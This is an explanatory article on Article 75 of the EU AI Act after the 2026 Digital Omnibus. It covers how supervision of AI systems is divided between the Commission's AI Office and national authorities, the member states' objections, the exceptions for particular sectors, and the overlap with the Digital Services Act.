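# Article 75 of the EU AI Act: AI Office supervision of AI systems under the Digital Omnibus on AI

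## How the AI Act divided supervision, and what the Commission proposed to change

Article 75 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, determines which public authority supervises certain AI systems. Since 27 July 2026, it has made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the exclusive supervisor of two groups: AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems that belong to the largest online platforms and search engines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced this change. Before that, national authorities supervised most AI systems, and it was unclear how far the AI Office's powers displaced theirs.

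### Models, systems and who answers for them

When a company trains a large language model and sells a chatbot built on it, the AI Act applies separate rules to the model and the chatbot. The model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build it into many different products. The chatbot, which is what people use, is an AI system. The rules for models include extra duties, such as model evaluation and risk assessment, for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules for systems depend mostly on the system's purpose. The Act bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is connected with a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it serves a listed purpose, such as sorting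 job applications (Annex III).

Our company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free (the definition is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If a bank buys the chatbot for its staff, the bank is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and in a professional capacity. Someone who chats with it at home for fun is neither a provider nor a deployer.

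Suppose a second company licenses the same model and builds a recruitment tool on it. That company is the tool's provider, even though it did not train the model. The chatbot and the recruitment tool may run on identical underlying software, but Article 75 treats them differently because only the chatbot comes from the company that made the model.

A market surveillance authority is a public body, usually national, that checks products after they have gone on sale. The idea comes from ordinary EU product law, where such authorities look for unsafe toys or faulty appliances. The European Parliament researcher Tristan Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) that under the Act these authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. For high-risk systems, they also get full access to the documentation and to the provider's training and testing data. They can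 get the source code only if they show that they need it to assess the system, and that they have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's other material or found them insufficient.

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act should be read as a reference to the Commission. Giving a power to the AI Office therefore means giving it to the Commission.

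### The arrangement of 2024

The original Act set separate supervision arrangements for AI models and AI systems. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority concerned about a model can ask the Commission to act but cannot use those powers itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the obligations on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

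Supervision of AI systems was mainly national, and one country could have several authorities responsible for it. The financial supervisor is normally the authority for high-risk systems that a bank uses in direct connection with its financial services. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, it is the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Authorities with experience of a particular product, such as medical devices, supervise the AI in that product. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate its authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states.

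In outline, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that the recruitment tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would evaluate it against the Act. If the tool fails, the authority would order the second company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond that country, the authority would inform the Commission and the other member states. If the company does nothing, the authority could restrict the tool on its national market or remove it from that market.

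The chatbot fits this scheme less well because the Commission supervises the company's model while national authorities supervise its product, and much of the evidence about the product will be in the model. Article 75 of the 2024 Act dealt with this overlap in three paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 covered same-provider systems, such as the chatbot. It gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" and, for that purpose, all the powers of a market surveillance authority.

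Paragraph 2 concerned general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, if they could be used directly for at least one high-risk purpose. For example, a personnel department might ask a general chatbot to rank candidates. If national authorities had sufficient reason to think such a system broke the rules, they had to cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it and inform the other national authorities.

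Paragraph 3 applied when a national authority investigating a high-risk system, such as the recruitment tool, could not get the information it needed about the model despite making all appropriate efforts. The authority could then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office had to supply whatever information it considered relevant within 30 days. Paragraphs 2 and 3 are still in the Act, and the argument was about paragraph 1.

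Paragraph 1 did not contain the word "exclusive". Article 88 does, so the legislators knew how to exclude national authorities when they wanted to. Paragraph 1 gave the AI Office powers over the chatbot without taking any away from the national authorities, whose general responsibility for AI systems came from elsewhere in the Act. Paragraph 2 also suggested that national authorities kept a role. They were expected to form a view on whether a general-purpose system complied and then to cooperate in evaluating it, with no exception for systems whose provider had also built the model. A chatbot sold by the company that trained its model is a clear example of such a system. Lawyers at Covington, discussing the Commission's proposal on the firm's blog Inside Privacy, concluded that the existing Act "arguably" gave national authorities shared competence.

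Recital 161 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that where the model and system come from the same provider, supervision should take place at Union level through the AI Office "to avoid overlapping competences". National authorities remain responsible "in all other cases". This strongly suggests that the AI Office alone would supervise the chatbot. But a recital only helps to interpret an article. It is not binding, and it cannot easily supply a word that the article leaves out. The legislators of 2024 probably did mean the AI Office to take the lead on same-provider systems, but a national authority that opened a case against the chatbot would still have had a respectable argument that it was entitled to do so.

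### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 836, was the AI half of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The other half dealt with data protection, cybersecurity and related legislation. Most of the attention went to the AI proposal's postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission presented the new Article 75 as a way to simplify oversight.

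The proposal's first element would have made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for same-provider systems. The new wording also covered "supervision and enforcement", whereas the old paragraph referred to monitoring and supervising. The AI Office alone would have supervised our company's chatbot. National authorities would have remained responsible for the recruitment tool, because its provider did not develop the model.

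The only exception was for systems related to the products in Annex I. If our company used its own model in a medical device, the authorities that already supervise medical devices would remain responsible. The European Commission presented this as a clarification, but it also reduced the AI Office's powers. The 2024 paragraph had no exception for products, so as worded it covered that device too.

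The second element was new to Article 75. The AI Office would also become exclusively competent for platform AI, meaning any AI system that is, or is integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has designated these services under the Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), the EU's law on online platforms, and already supervises them under that law. The AI Office would supervise platform AI regardless of who made the model, including when a designated social network builds another company's model into its service. The system would not need to use a general-purpose model, so a recommendation system that the platform trained for that single purpose would also count.

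The proposal was much less definite about the AI Office's powers. It gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority but left the details to an implementing act, a set of rules that the Commission adopts under a power granted by a law. That act would define the Office's enforcement powers and procedures, including its ability to impose fines, within the ceilings already in the AI Act. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission would have been writing the rules for its own enforcement. The proposal itself guaranteed providers some procedural rights, taken from EU product law.

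A further paragraph would make the Commission responsible for assessing some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision before they go on sale. It would cover systems that need an assessment by an outside body, which among the uses listed in Annex III currently means only biometric systems. The Commission would organise and carry out the assessment itself or entrust it to one of the specialised bodies that do such work for other products, and the provider would pay the fees. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory work and a planned EU-level scheme for testing innovative systems, 15 of whom it could find by moving people internally.

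### From proposal to law

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Each first settles its own negotiating position, called a mandate. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| March 2026 | The Council agrees its mandate |
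| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its mandate |
| 28–29 April 2026 | The second trilogue ends without a deal |
| 6–7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement overnight |
| 13 May 2026 | The member states' ambassadors to the EU confirm the agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of Parliament and Council sign it |
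| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The Omnibus took eight months, which is quick for EU legislation, because it had a deadline of 2 August 2026. The original Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from that date, and the Omnibus was meant to postpone them. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* explained during the negotiations that a long enough delay would leave companies facing the original date. The new law took effect six days before the deadline.

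The second and last scheduled negotiating session began on 28 April, ran for about twelve hours, into the next morning, and ended without agreement. By then the institutions had agreed on new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Conventus Law, the talks failed over how to assess AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which companies would otherwise have to satisfy alongside the AI Act. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported a second dispute, over the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

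On these accounts, the main disputes were not about Article 75. Their outcome also had little effect on it. The final text moves machinery from one part of Annex I to another, so that AI in machines falls mainly under the machinery rules. Article 75's exception for products covers all of Annex I, so it still includes machinery. The ban on nudifier apps was added to the prohibited practices in Article 5 and applies from 2 December 2026.

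Article 75 changed considerably during the negotiations. The final version keeps both groups of AI systems that the Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise, but adds further exceptions for same-provider systems. It also extends the same-provider group to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same undertaking (in EU law, a single economic unit). Four new articles in the AI Act itself, 75a to 75d, replace the promised implementing act on enforcement powers.

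## The case for one EU supervisor, and the objections to it

The European Commission wanted the AI Office to be the only supervisor of same-provider systems and platform AI because it thought one authority would do the job better than 27, and for less money. It made this case briefly in the proposal's recitals and at greater length in the attached financial statement, where it had to explain what the EU would add to the work of the member states.

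The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 member states, made in February 2026, on a redraft by the government then chairing the Council. The redraft had already narrowed the AI Office's role a little. Spain did not object to the basic division of supervision, Germany supported part of the plan, and France reserved its position on the whole article. Austria, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden had objections, though Poland also saw technical and organisational advantages in centralising supervision.

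### One authority instead of 27

The European Commission argued that a single authority would reduce the risk of conflicting decisions and spare companies the work of dealing with several regulators. For example, if national authorities share responsibility for a chatbot sold throughout the EU, one might decide that it breaks the Act's transparency rules while another finds nothing wrong. The company would have to answer to both, and might end up selling different versions in different countries.

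Some businesses had asked for a single supervisor. In a Commission survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, 57% expected divided supervision to cause them difficulty. Only 44 companies took part, and because most of the Act did not yet apply, their answers reflected concerns more than experience.

Estonia asked why national authorities would be insufficient. The AI Office would have exclusive competence regardless of a system's risk, even in cases that concerned only one country. Estonia wanted to limit the Office to cases with a cross-border element, but according to the Commission, systems built on large models usually go on sale in every member state at once. If that is right, Estonia's limit would have kept few cases away from the Office, and companies could have begun each case by disputing whether it was cross-border.

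Germany objected that centralisation would itself divide supervision, because responsibility would depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. The AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool made by the model's own developer, while a national authority would supervise another company's tool built on the same model for the same purpose, and the two authorities could disagree about the same practice. The Commission expected national authorities to treat the AI Office's approach as guidance. They may well do so, but the proposed Article 75 did not oblige them to.

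The promise of a single regulator also applies mainly to providers. Under the final text, a bank that buys a provider's chatbot remains under national supervision as a deployer, so a problem with the chatbot at the bank could still involve both EU and national supervisors.

The Netherlands pointed out another drawback of exclusive competence. If the AI Office decided not to pursue a case, national authorities could not step in, even if they suspected a breach. The final text lets them ask the AI Office to act and gives the Office four months to reply, which is weaker than a power to act themselves.

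### Knowledge of the model

The AI Office already supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission argued that assessing a model together with the same company's systems would give a fuller picture of the risks and bring rare expertise together. If a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the cause may be the model's training or the instructions and filters the company added later. An authority that has the evidence on both can find the cause more easily than one that has to ask for some of it. The Commission also had in mind AI agents, which can take decisions with serious consequences on their own.

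This is probably the Commission's best argument, but it does not match the boundary the Commission drew. The second company's recruitment tool runs on the same model, so knowledge of the model is just as useful for judging that tool. The tool still stays under a national authority, which can ask the AI Office for information about the model. If that arrangement is good enough for the recruitment tool, it is not obvious why it would fail for the chatbot.

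One possible answer is that our company controls both the model and the chatbot. It can move a safeguard from one to the other, so a supervisor who sees only the chatbot may miss the change. The second company cannot do this because it can change little about the model.

Germany's position fitted the argument better than the proposal did. Germany wanted the AI Office to supervise systems from providers of models with systemic risk, except systems covered by product law. The Office has the most reason to study models with systemic risk. The proposal covered every general-purpose model, including small ones that the Office may never examine in detail.

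A supervisor also needs to understand more than the model. The Netherlands warned that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field where people use the system. Knowing something about recruitment and employment law, for example, helps a supervisor judge whether a tool ranks job applicants fairly. Germany had a similar concern about financial supervision, and several governments asked to exempt particular sectors.

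### Specialists, staff and cost

The European Commission also argued that member states were struggling to find specialists, and that the AI Office could supervise the most complex systems instead. AI experts are scarce, and the private sector wants them too. The Commission reported that many member states had asked for more centralisation for this reason. Germany was sceptical of the plan as a whole but accepted that it might reduce the burden on national authorities.

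The delays in setting up those authorities support the argument. Seven months after the deadline, most member states were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points. Germany and Ireland, which both wanted to limit the AI Office's role, were also looking for more time to organise their own supervision. Germany had suggested extending the deadline, or having a standstill period before the Commission started legal action against countries that had missed it, and Ireland asked in its February comments for this suggestion to be considered further.

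Still, the change to Article 75 will remain after governments have caught up. They have more time to do so now that the rules for high-risk systems are postponed until at least December 2027, and they will have to build their authorities in any case. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to the member states on 15 December, the European Commission assured them that their existing resources would not be wasted, because national authorities would continue to supervise all other AI systems. But this means the EU will pay for a central supervisor on top of 27 national structures.

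The Commission nevertheless expected the change to save roughly €3.7 million a year. It told the governments that they would need 117 full-time staff between them to supervise the systems it wanted to transfer. This assumed ten people in each of ten countries and one in each of the other 17. The AI Office would need about half as many.

That saving assumes an average cost of €60,000 per person, both in Brussels and in the member states. The European Commission's financial statement budgets about €5.8 million for the salaries of 53 staff in 2027, or about €109,000 each. If we use the higher figure for the AI Office and leave the national estimate unchanged, the saving falls to about €1.2 million. This is a small sum for either side, and the estimate of 117 national staff is rough, so the case for centralising has to rest on the quality of supervision.

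The AI Office needs enough people for that. The 53 posts included three for a planned EU-level testing scheme, which leaves 50 for supervision. The Commission estimated that these staff would supervise at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more on platforms, and hundreds of smaller platform systems that do not use general-purpose models. Even without the smaller ones, that is six or seven systems per person. The work includes examining documentation and training data, handling complaints and serious incidents, and imposing penalties. The Commission warned that the number of systems could be much higher.

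Several governments expected the AI Office's share of supervision to grow. Poland thought that if the development of models became concentrated in fewer companies, most supervision of AI could move to the EU in practice. The Netherlands predicted the same result from the opposite trend, in which models become easier to make and more organisations build systems on their own models. Both could be right, because the AI Office's share stays small only if most companies build their products on models they license from someone else.

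The staffing plan relied heavily on temporary arrangements. The Commission planned to draw 15 of the 53 people from within the AI Office, though it acknowledged that the Office's staff were already fully occupied with the Act. The other 38 posts were new and all for external staff, a category that includes contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. The total budget was about €11.9 million up to the end of 2027, most of it from Digital Europe, the EU's funding programme for digital technology.

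Austria wanted the AI Office to meet the same requirements as national authorities, including sufficient resources. Parliament and the Council added a clause on resources to Article 64 of the AI Act. Under recital 29 of the final text, the Commission should give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The call for permanent staff departs from the Commission's plan. But the recital does not affect the EU's next long-term budget or its annual budget procedure, so the number of posts depends on later negotiations.

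Member states will also still do some of the work. Sweden noted that the AI Office could ask national authorities for help, and that large requests could disrupt their own work. It wanted the authorities to be able to refuse in defined circumstances, as they already can under EU product law when another country's authority asks for help.

### Platforms already under Commission supervision

The argument for platform AI is different because the AI Office may have no special knowledge of the model. The European Commission relied instead on its existing role under the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services and to undergo audits. Under the proposal, these assessments and audits would be the starting point for examining a platform's AI. The authorities would also take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct,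 so that the total remained proportionate.

Germany supported this part of the plan. It is easier to defend than the rules on same-provider systems because the companies already answer to the Commission for the same services. If a platform's AI chatbot spreads illegal content, separate investigations by the Commission and a national AI authority would largely overlap.

Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters, disagreed. In its comments to the Council of the European Union, it urged caution until there had been time to assess whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. The Commission had described its experience with that law as encouraging, citing its action against several platforms and its work with national authorities on guidance. These examples show that the Commission has been active, but they are not enough to show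 that the division of powers works well.

Ireland also pointed out that the Digital Services Act leaves national authorities some of the supervision of even the largest platforms. The proposed Article 75 would give them no role in supervising the AI in those platforms. Ireland suggested that the AI Office act only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted on the same infringement. This would have protected the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it is established. It would also have left Ireland with first responsibility for many of the most important cases. The final text keeps the AI Office's exclusive role and adds the justification that these platforms can cause "complex and large societal harms".

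### A political body as supervisor

Austria wrote that an EU authority supervising AI in policing, migration or the courts would have to be independent, and that the AI Office "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". The Office is part of the Commission, which proposes laws, negotiates with governments and has a political leadership. Supervisors learn a great deal about how an organisation works and what data it holds. Austria said that even national governments could not give this task to just any authority, because the supervisor's powers might allow others to interfere with the police or the courts.

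The Netherlands and Poland were worried about the same access. The Netherlands described a case in which a police force or court uses a system that the AI Office supervises, and officials from Brussels arrive to inspect national premises. Poland feared that the Commission could gain access to public bodies' databases containing personal information about millions of people, and wanted detailed limits to prevent anyone from identifying those people.

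The European Commission had already replied to the governments that the independence requirements for national authorities would not apply to the AI Office, because it would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one. The Commission also said the Office did not need to become a separate agency, since the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself.

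This explains why the arrangement might be lawful, but it does not address Austria's concern about political influence. The comparison with competition law is reasonable when the AI Office investigates a company's chatbot, but less reassuring when the investigation extends to a police force, because competition cases are normally about businesses. The final text partly moved away from the Commission's distinction. Under recital 33 of the regulation, the AI Office has "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority" for the systems it supervises. The recital requires the Office to respect fundamental rights but does not make it independent of the rest of the Commission.

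Spain saw a narrower conflict of interest in the plan for the Commission to assess certain high-risk systems before they went on sale. If one of these systems later proved unsafe, the Commission would have to investigate a product it had approved itself. Spain wanted the Commission to go through an outside check of its competence and impartiality, as the specialised assessment bodies do, but did not make this a condition of its support.

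### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for legislation with significant effects, comparing several ways of reaching the same goal. It did not prepare one for the Omnibus, explaining that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. It published an analysis of costs and stakeholders' views instead.

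For Article 75, this explanation is hard to accept. The Commission did compare two options, the 117 national staff and a smaller team in Brussels, and governments soon proposed others. Germany would have centralised supervision only for platforms and for providers of the most powerful models. Estonia would have centralised it only for cross-border cases. Ireland would have centralised supervision of platforms only when the home authority had failed to act.

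In its proposal, the Commission also said little about subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only when member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. It reasoned that the AI Act is an EU law, so only the EU can amend it. That is true, but it does not answer Estonia's question about why national authorities could not do this work.

Sweden told the Council of the European Union that some of the changes, especially those affecting national authorities, would normally require a careful impact assessment. By then its criticism also applied to the Council's own redraft, which had added several new articles on enforcement without an assessment.

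## Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75(1) makes the AI Office exclusively competent for AI systems that fall into at least one of two categories. Same-provider systems are based on a general-purpose model that the system's own provider, or another provider in the same undertaking, developed. Platform AI is any system that is itself a designated very large online platform or search engine, or is "integrated into" one. The four exceptions apply only to the same-provider category.

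The table compares the European Union's final text with the earlier versions, which come from a four-column document of 8 May 2026. That document shows the positions of the European Commission, Parliament and the Council alongside the draft agreement.

| | Proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's role | Exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive |
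| Who developed model and system | Same provider | Same provider or group of undertakings | Same provider or undertaking | Same provider or undertaking |
| Exception for Annex I products | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for critical infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for police and border authorities | No | No | Yes | Yes, but unclear wording |
| Exception for financial institutions | No | No | Yes | Only for systems under Article 74(6) |
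| Exception for the administration of justice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on deployers | None stated | None stated | Yes | Yes |

Parliament would have given the AI Office "powers to supervise and enforce" without making it the only supervisor. This is close to the 2024 wording and would have left the same doubt about whether national authorities could also act. Parliament would have removed that doubt for platforms by letting the authority in the platform's home country act if the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement. Ireland had wanted the home authority to go first. The negotiators chose the Council's version, which gives the home authority no such power.

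### Same provider, same undertaking

The AI Office supervises our company's chatbot, which is the simplest case. National authorities supervise a start-up's app built on the same model, even if the app does exactly what the chatbot does.

Suppose a company develops an AI model and sells a chatbot based on it through a subsidiary. Under the European Commission's proposal, the model and the chatbot would have had different providers, so national authorities would have supervised the chatbot. A company could have chosen its supervisor by choosing which subsidiary put the product on the market. Parliament and the Council both changed this, so the AI Office now supervises the subsidiary's chatbot.

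They used different words, however, and the choice worried some governments. Commenting in February on the Council's redraft of the European Commission's proposal, Czechia pointed out that the AI Act's article on penalties already uses "undertaking" for a single offender, and asked for a definition or another term. Italy feared that countries would interpret the word differently and clash with the AI Office over who was responsible, and suggested "group" instead. The final text keeps "undertaking", and neither Article 75 nor recital 31, which explains this part of the article, defines it.

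In EU competition law, companies generally belong to the same undertaking if one has decisive influence over the other's conduct. If the same test applies here, a wholly owned subsidiary is easy to classify. A joint venture is harder, as is a model developer in which a large technology company holds a substantial minority stake, because the answer could depend on confidential shareholder agreements.

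The definition is also harder to apply to a product that uses more than one model. Some products send simple requests to the company's own model and difficult ones to a model licensed from another company. The AI Office could plausibly claim authority over such a product because part of it fits the definition, but Article 75 has no rule for mixed cases.

### What stays with national authorities

The Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted to leave AI related to Annex I products, such as medical devices, with the authorities that already supervise them. Parliament and the Council added an exception for point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. If a company used its own model in a safety system for an electricity grid, a national authority would supervise that system.

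The other exceptions came from the Council. Austria wanted independent national authorities to keep supervising AI in policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts. It thought public bodies in these areas might well train general-purpose models and build systems on them for their own use, which would have made the AI Office their supervisor. The Netherlands suggested that national authorities keep their powers alongside the AI Office's in these areas and for decisions on public benefits.

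In its third redraft, the Council presidency added exceptions for law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 6 March, presents them as a clear list of cases in which national authorities remain competent.

Austria got less than this list suggests, because the exception for police and border authorities depends on who provides the system. It applies when a police force develops its own. If the force buys a system from our company, our company is the provider, so the AI Office supervises the system and a national authority supervises how the police use it. Police forces probably buy far more AI than they build on models of their own, so this exception may rarely matter. The exceptions for critical infrastructure and justice depend on a system's purpose, so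 they apply whoever makes it. For example, if our company sells judges a tool that helps them interpret the law, a national authority supervises the tool.

The list of exceptions leaves out some of the areas that the two governments named, including public benefits and asylum offices that are not border authorities. Point 8 of Annex III includes both justice and democratic processes, but the exception covers only justice. If our company built a system for influencing how people vote, the AI Office would supervise it.

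The European Data Protection Supervisor still supervises AI systems that EU institutions provide or use. Parliament wanted to state this in Article 75. The final text states it only in recital 31, but this should make little difference because the rule is already binding under Article 74(9).

### The reference to Article 74(6)

The exception for police forces, border authorities and financial institutions applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI that financial institutions use in direct connection with their services. The equivalent provision for policing, migration and justice is Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would therefore almost never cover a police system.

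This probably happened during drafting. The Council's mandate applied the condition only to financial institutions, which had to be subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law. The negotiators replaced that condition with the reference to Article 74(6). The draft agreement in the European Commission, Parliament and Council document has no comma between "financial institutions" and "insofar", so the condition still reads naturally as applying to those institutions alone. The published law has a comma there, which makes the condition look as if it applies to the whole list.

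A court would probably still apply it only to financial institutions, because the literal reading would leave the words about police and border authorities with almost no effect. That reading would also conflict with recital 31, under which national authorities should stay responsible, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. But a police force that wanted to rely on the exception might first have to win this argument.

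The new condition narrowed the exception for banks. The Council's version covered every same-provider system from a regulated financial institution, but the final text covers only those that are high-risk and directly connected with financial services. For example, if a bank trains a general-purpose model and builds two systems on it, the financial supervisor is responsible for the one that scores loan applicants, and the AI Office is responsible for the one that helps staff write emails.

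Ireland had asked whether the AI Office would supervise credit scoring when the same provider had developed both the system and the model. That now depends on who the provider is. The national financial supervisor still oversees a bank's own system, but the AI Office supervises a company that sells banks a credit-scoring tool built on its own model.

The European Central Bank (2026) did not ask for the financial exception in its opinion on the Omnibus, nor did it discuss the AI Office's competence. It issued the opinion on 13 March, a week after the note on the Council's third redraft and, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the same day the Council adopted its mandate. The bank regarded enforcement of the AI Act as outside its own job of supervising the soundness of banks, and asked for a clear legal basis for sharing information with the national authorities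 that enforce it.

The opinion nevertheless contains a practical argument for the exception. The European Central Bank explained that a bank's credit-scoring model is closely linked to the internal model it uses to calculate how much capital it must hold. If separate supervisors examine the two models at different times, they may give the bank conflicting guidance. Keeping credit scoring with a financial supervisor does not remove this problem, but that supervisor is more likely than the AI Office to understand both models.

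### Providers and their customers

Suppose our company builds its own hiring tool. The tool is high-risk because it helps employers choose staff, and there is no exception for employment, so the AI Office supervises our company as its provider. An employer who buys the tool is a deployer, which a national authority supervises. If our company also uses the tool to recruit its own staff, the AI Office supervises it in both roles. The same applies if a subsidiary uses the tool.

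The European Commission's proposal referred to the AI Act's obligations in relation to a system, without separating the provider's from the deployer's. The Council first limited the AI Office's supervision to providers' obligations, then added the obligations of deployers in the same undertaking as the provider. This limit keeps the AI Office from supervising every business that uses a popular chatbot.

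In its comments on the European Commission's plan, Austria argued that the 2024 Act already excluded all high-risk systems, which would include the hiring tool, from the AI Office's supervision. It reasoned that a general-purpose AI system serves many purposes, while authorities can only assess a high-risk system against a specific purpose.

Austria's argument does not fit the wording well. Article 75(1) covers systems based on general-purpose *models*, and a company can build a single-purpose tool on such a model. The final text also requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report serious incidents to the Office. If Austria were right, this duty would hardly ever apply to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

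### AI in the largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates online platforms and search engines as very large once they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 75, supervision depends on that designation. If a social network runs an assistant on our company's model and offers it under its own name, a national authority supervises the assistant until the Commission designates the network, and the AI Office supervises it from then on.

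If another company remains the assistant's provider and the network only builds it into its service, the AI Office supervises that company, however small it is, because its system is part of a designated platform. National authorities supervise the network's own duties under the AI Act, because the network is only a deployer and belongs to a different undertaking. This outcome is odd, since the legislators justified the AI Office's role in recital 32 by the reach and impact of the platforms. The mismatch is less serious because deployers have fewer duties than providers.

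An advertiser that uses the network's image generator is also a deployer. If it makes a deepfake for an advertisement, it normally has to disclose that the image is artificial. Ireland had cited such transparency duties as a reason for giving national authorities a larger role, because they already help to enforce the Digital Services Act's rules on advertising. Under the final text, national authorities enforce this duty against advertisers, while the AI Office supervises the network's own use of the generator.

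The exceptions apply only to same-provider systems, so the supervisor of a medical feature can change when the feature is added to a platform. Suppose a company makes an AI tool that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer, and the tool counts as a medical device. The national authorities for medical devices supervise it when it is a separate product. If a designated social network builds the tool into its service, the AI Office enforces the AI Act, while the national authorities still enforce the medical device rules.

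The exception for products was meant to avoid this kind of double supervision. The legislators may have overlooked the case or thought it too rare to matter. But the text is hard to read any other way, since recital 32 contains no exceptions for platforms either. A marketplace that uses AI to decide which customers may pay in instalments could raise the same problem with financial supervisors.

Which systems the AI Office supervises also depends on what "integrated into" means, and Article 75 does not define it. For example, an app store can be a very large online platform. An assistant that helps customers search the store fits the wording much better than an app sold there. It would be odd to treat every app on sale as part of the store, and the AI Office would then supervise an enormous number of apps, whoever had made their models.

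### Where the Digital Services Act comes in

As in the proposal, Recital 32 makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining a platform's AI. The Commission staff who enforce that law may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether the AI Act bans a particular practice. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

The recital also allows authorities to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, a restriction that was already in the European Commission's proposal. This weakens the case for having the Commission enforce both laws, because a company that expects a fine has good reason to refuse, and the AI Office would then have to request the same documents again under its own powers.

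The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the starting point. A risk assessment that a platform submits under the Digital Services Act is information obtained under that law. The AI Office can read the version the platform has to publish, but it may need the confidential parts.

The two laws can also lead to two fines. The authorities must respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that protects people and companies from being punished twice for the same offence, and they must take account of earlier fines for the same conduct. These duties should make a second fine smaller, but they do not rule one out in every case.

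The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can overlap, as with Grok, the chatbot that xAI develops and X offers inside its social network. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, partly over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. In such a case, the Commission examines whether the platform properly assessed and reduced its risks. The AI Act's ban on nudifier apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers AI systems that foreseeably produce such images without consent and lack reasonable safeguards.

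Grok is platform AI when it runs inside X and a same-provider system when it runs as a separate app on xAI's own model. The AI Office is therefore responsible for enforcing the new ban against Grok's provider in both cases. But under recital 32 it would need the company's agreement to use documents from the Digital Services Act proceedings, and it could not apply the ban to images made before December.

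The AI Office supervises ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT is designated under the Digital Services Act, because OpenAI developed both the model and the chatbot. Designation would change who supervises specialised features. National authorities would normally supervise a medical device built into ChatGPT, but if ChatGPT were a designated search engine, the AI Office would supervise that feature under the AI Act too.

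## What the AI Office can do, and what national authorities can still do

During the negotiations, Articles 75a to 75d replaced the implementing act in which the Commission had planned to define the AI Office's enforcement powers. Under the final text, the Commission may still write detailed rules, but only on time limits for penalties and on how a company can see the evidence against it.

### Why the powers moved into the Act

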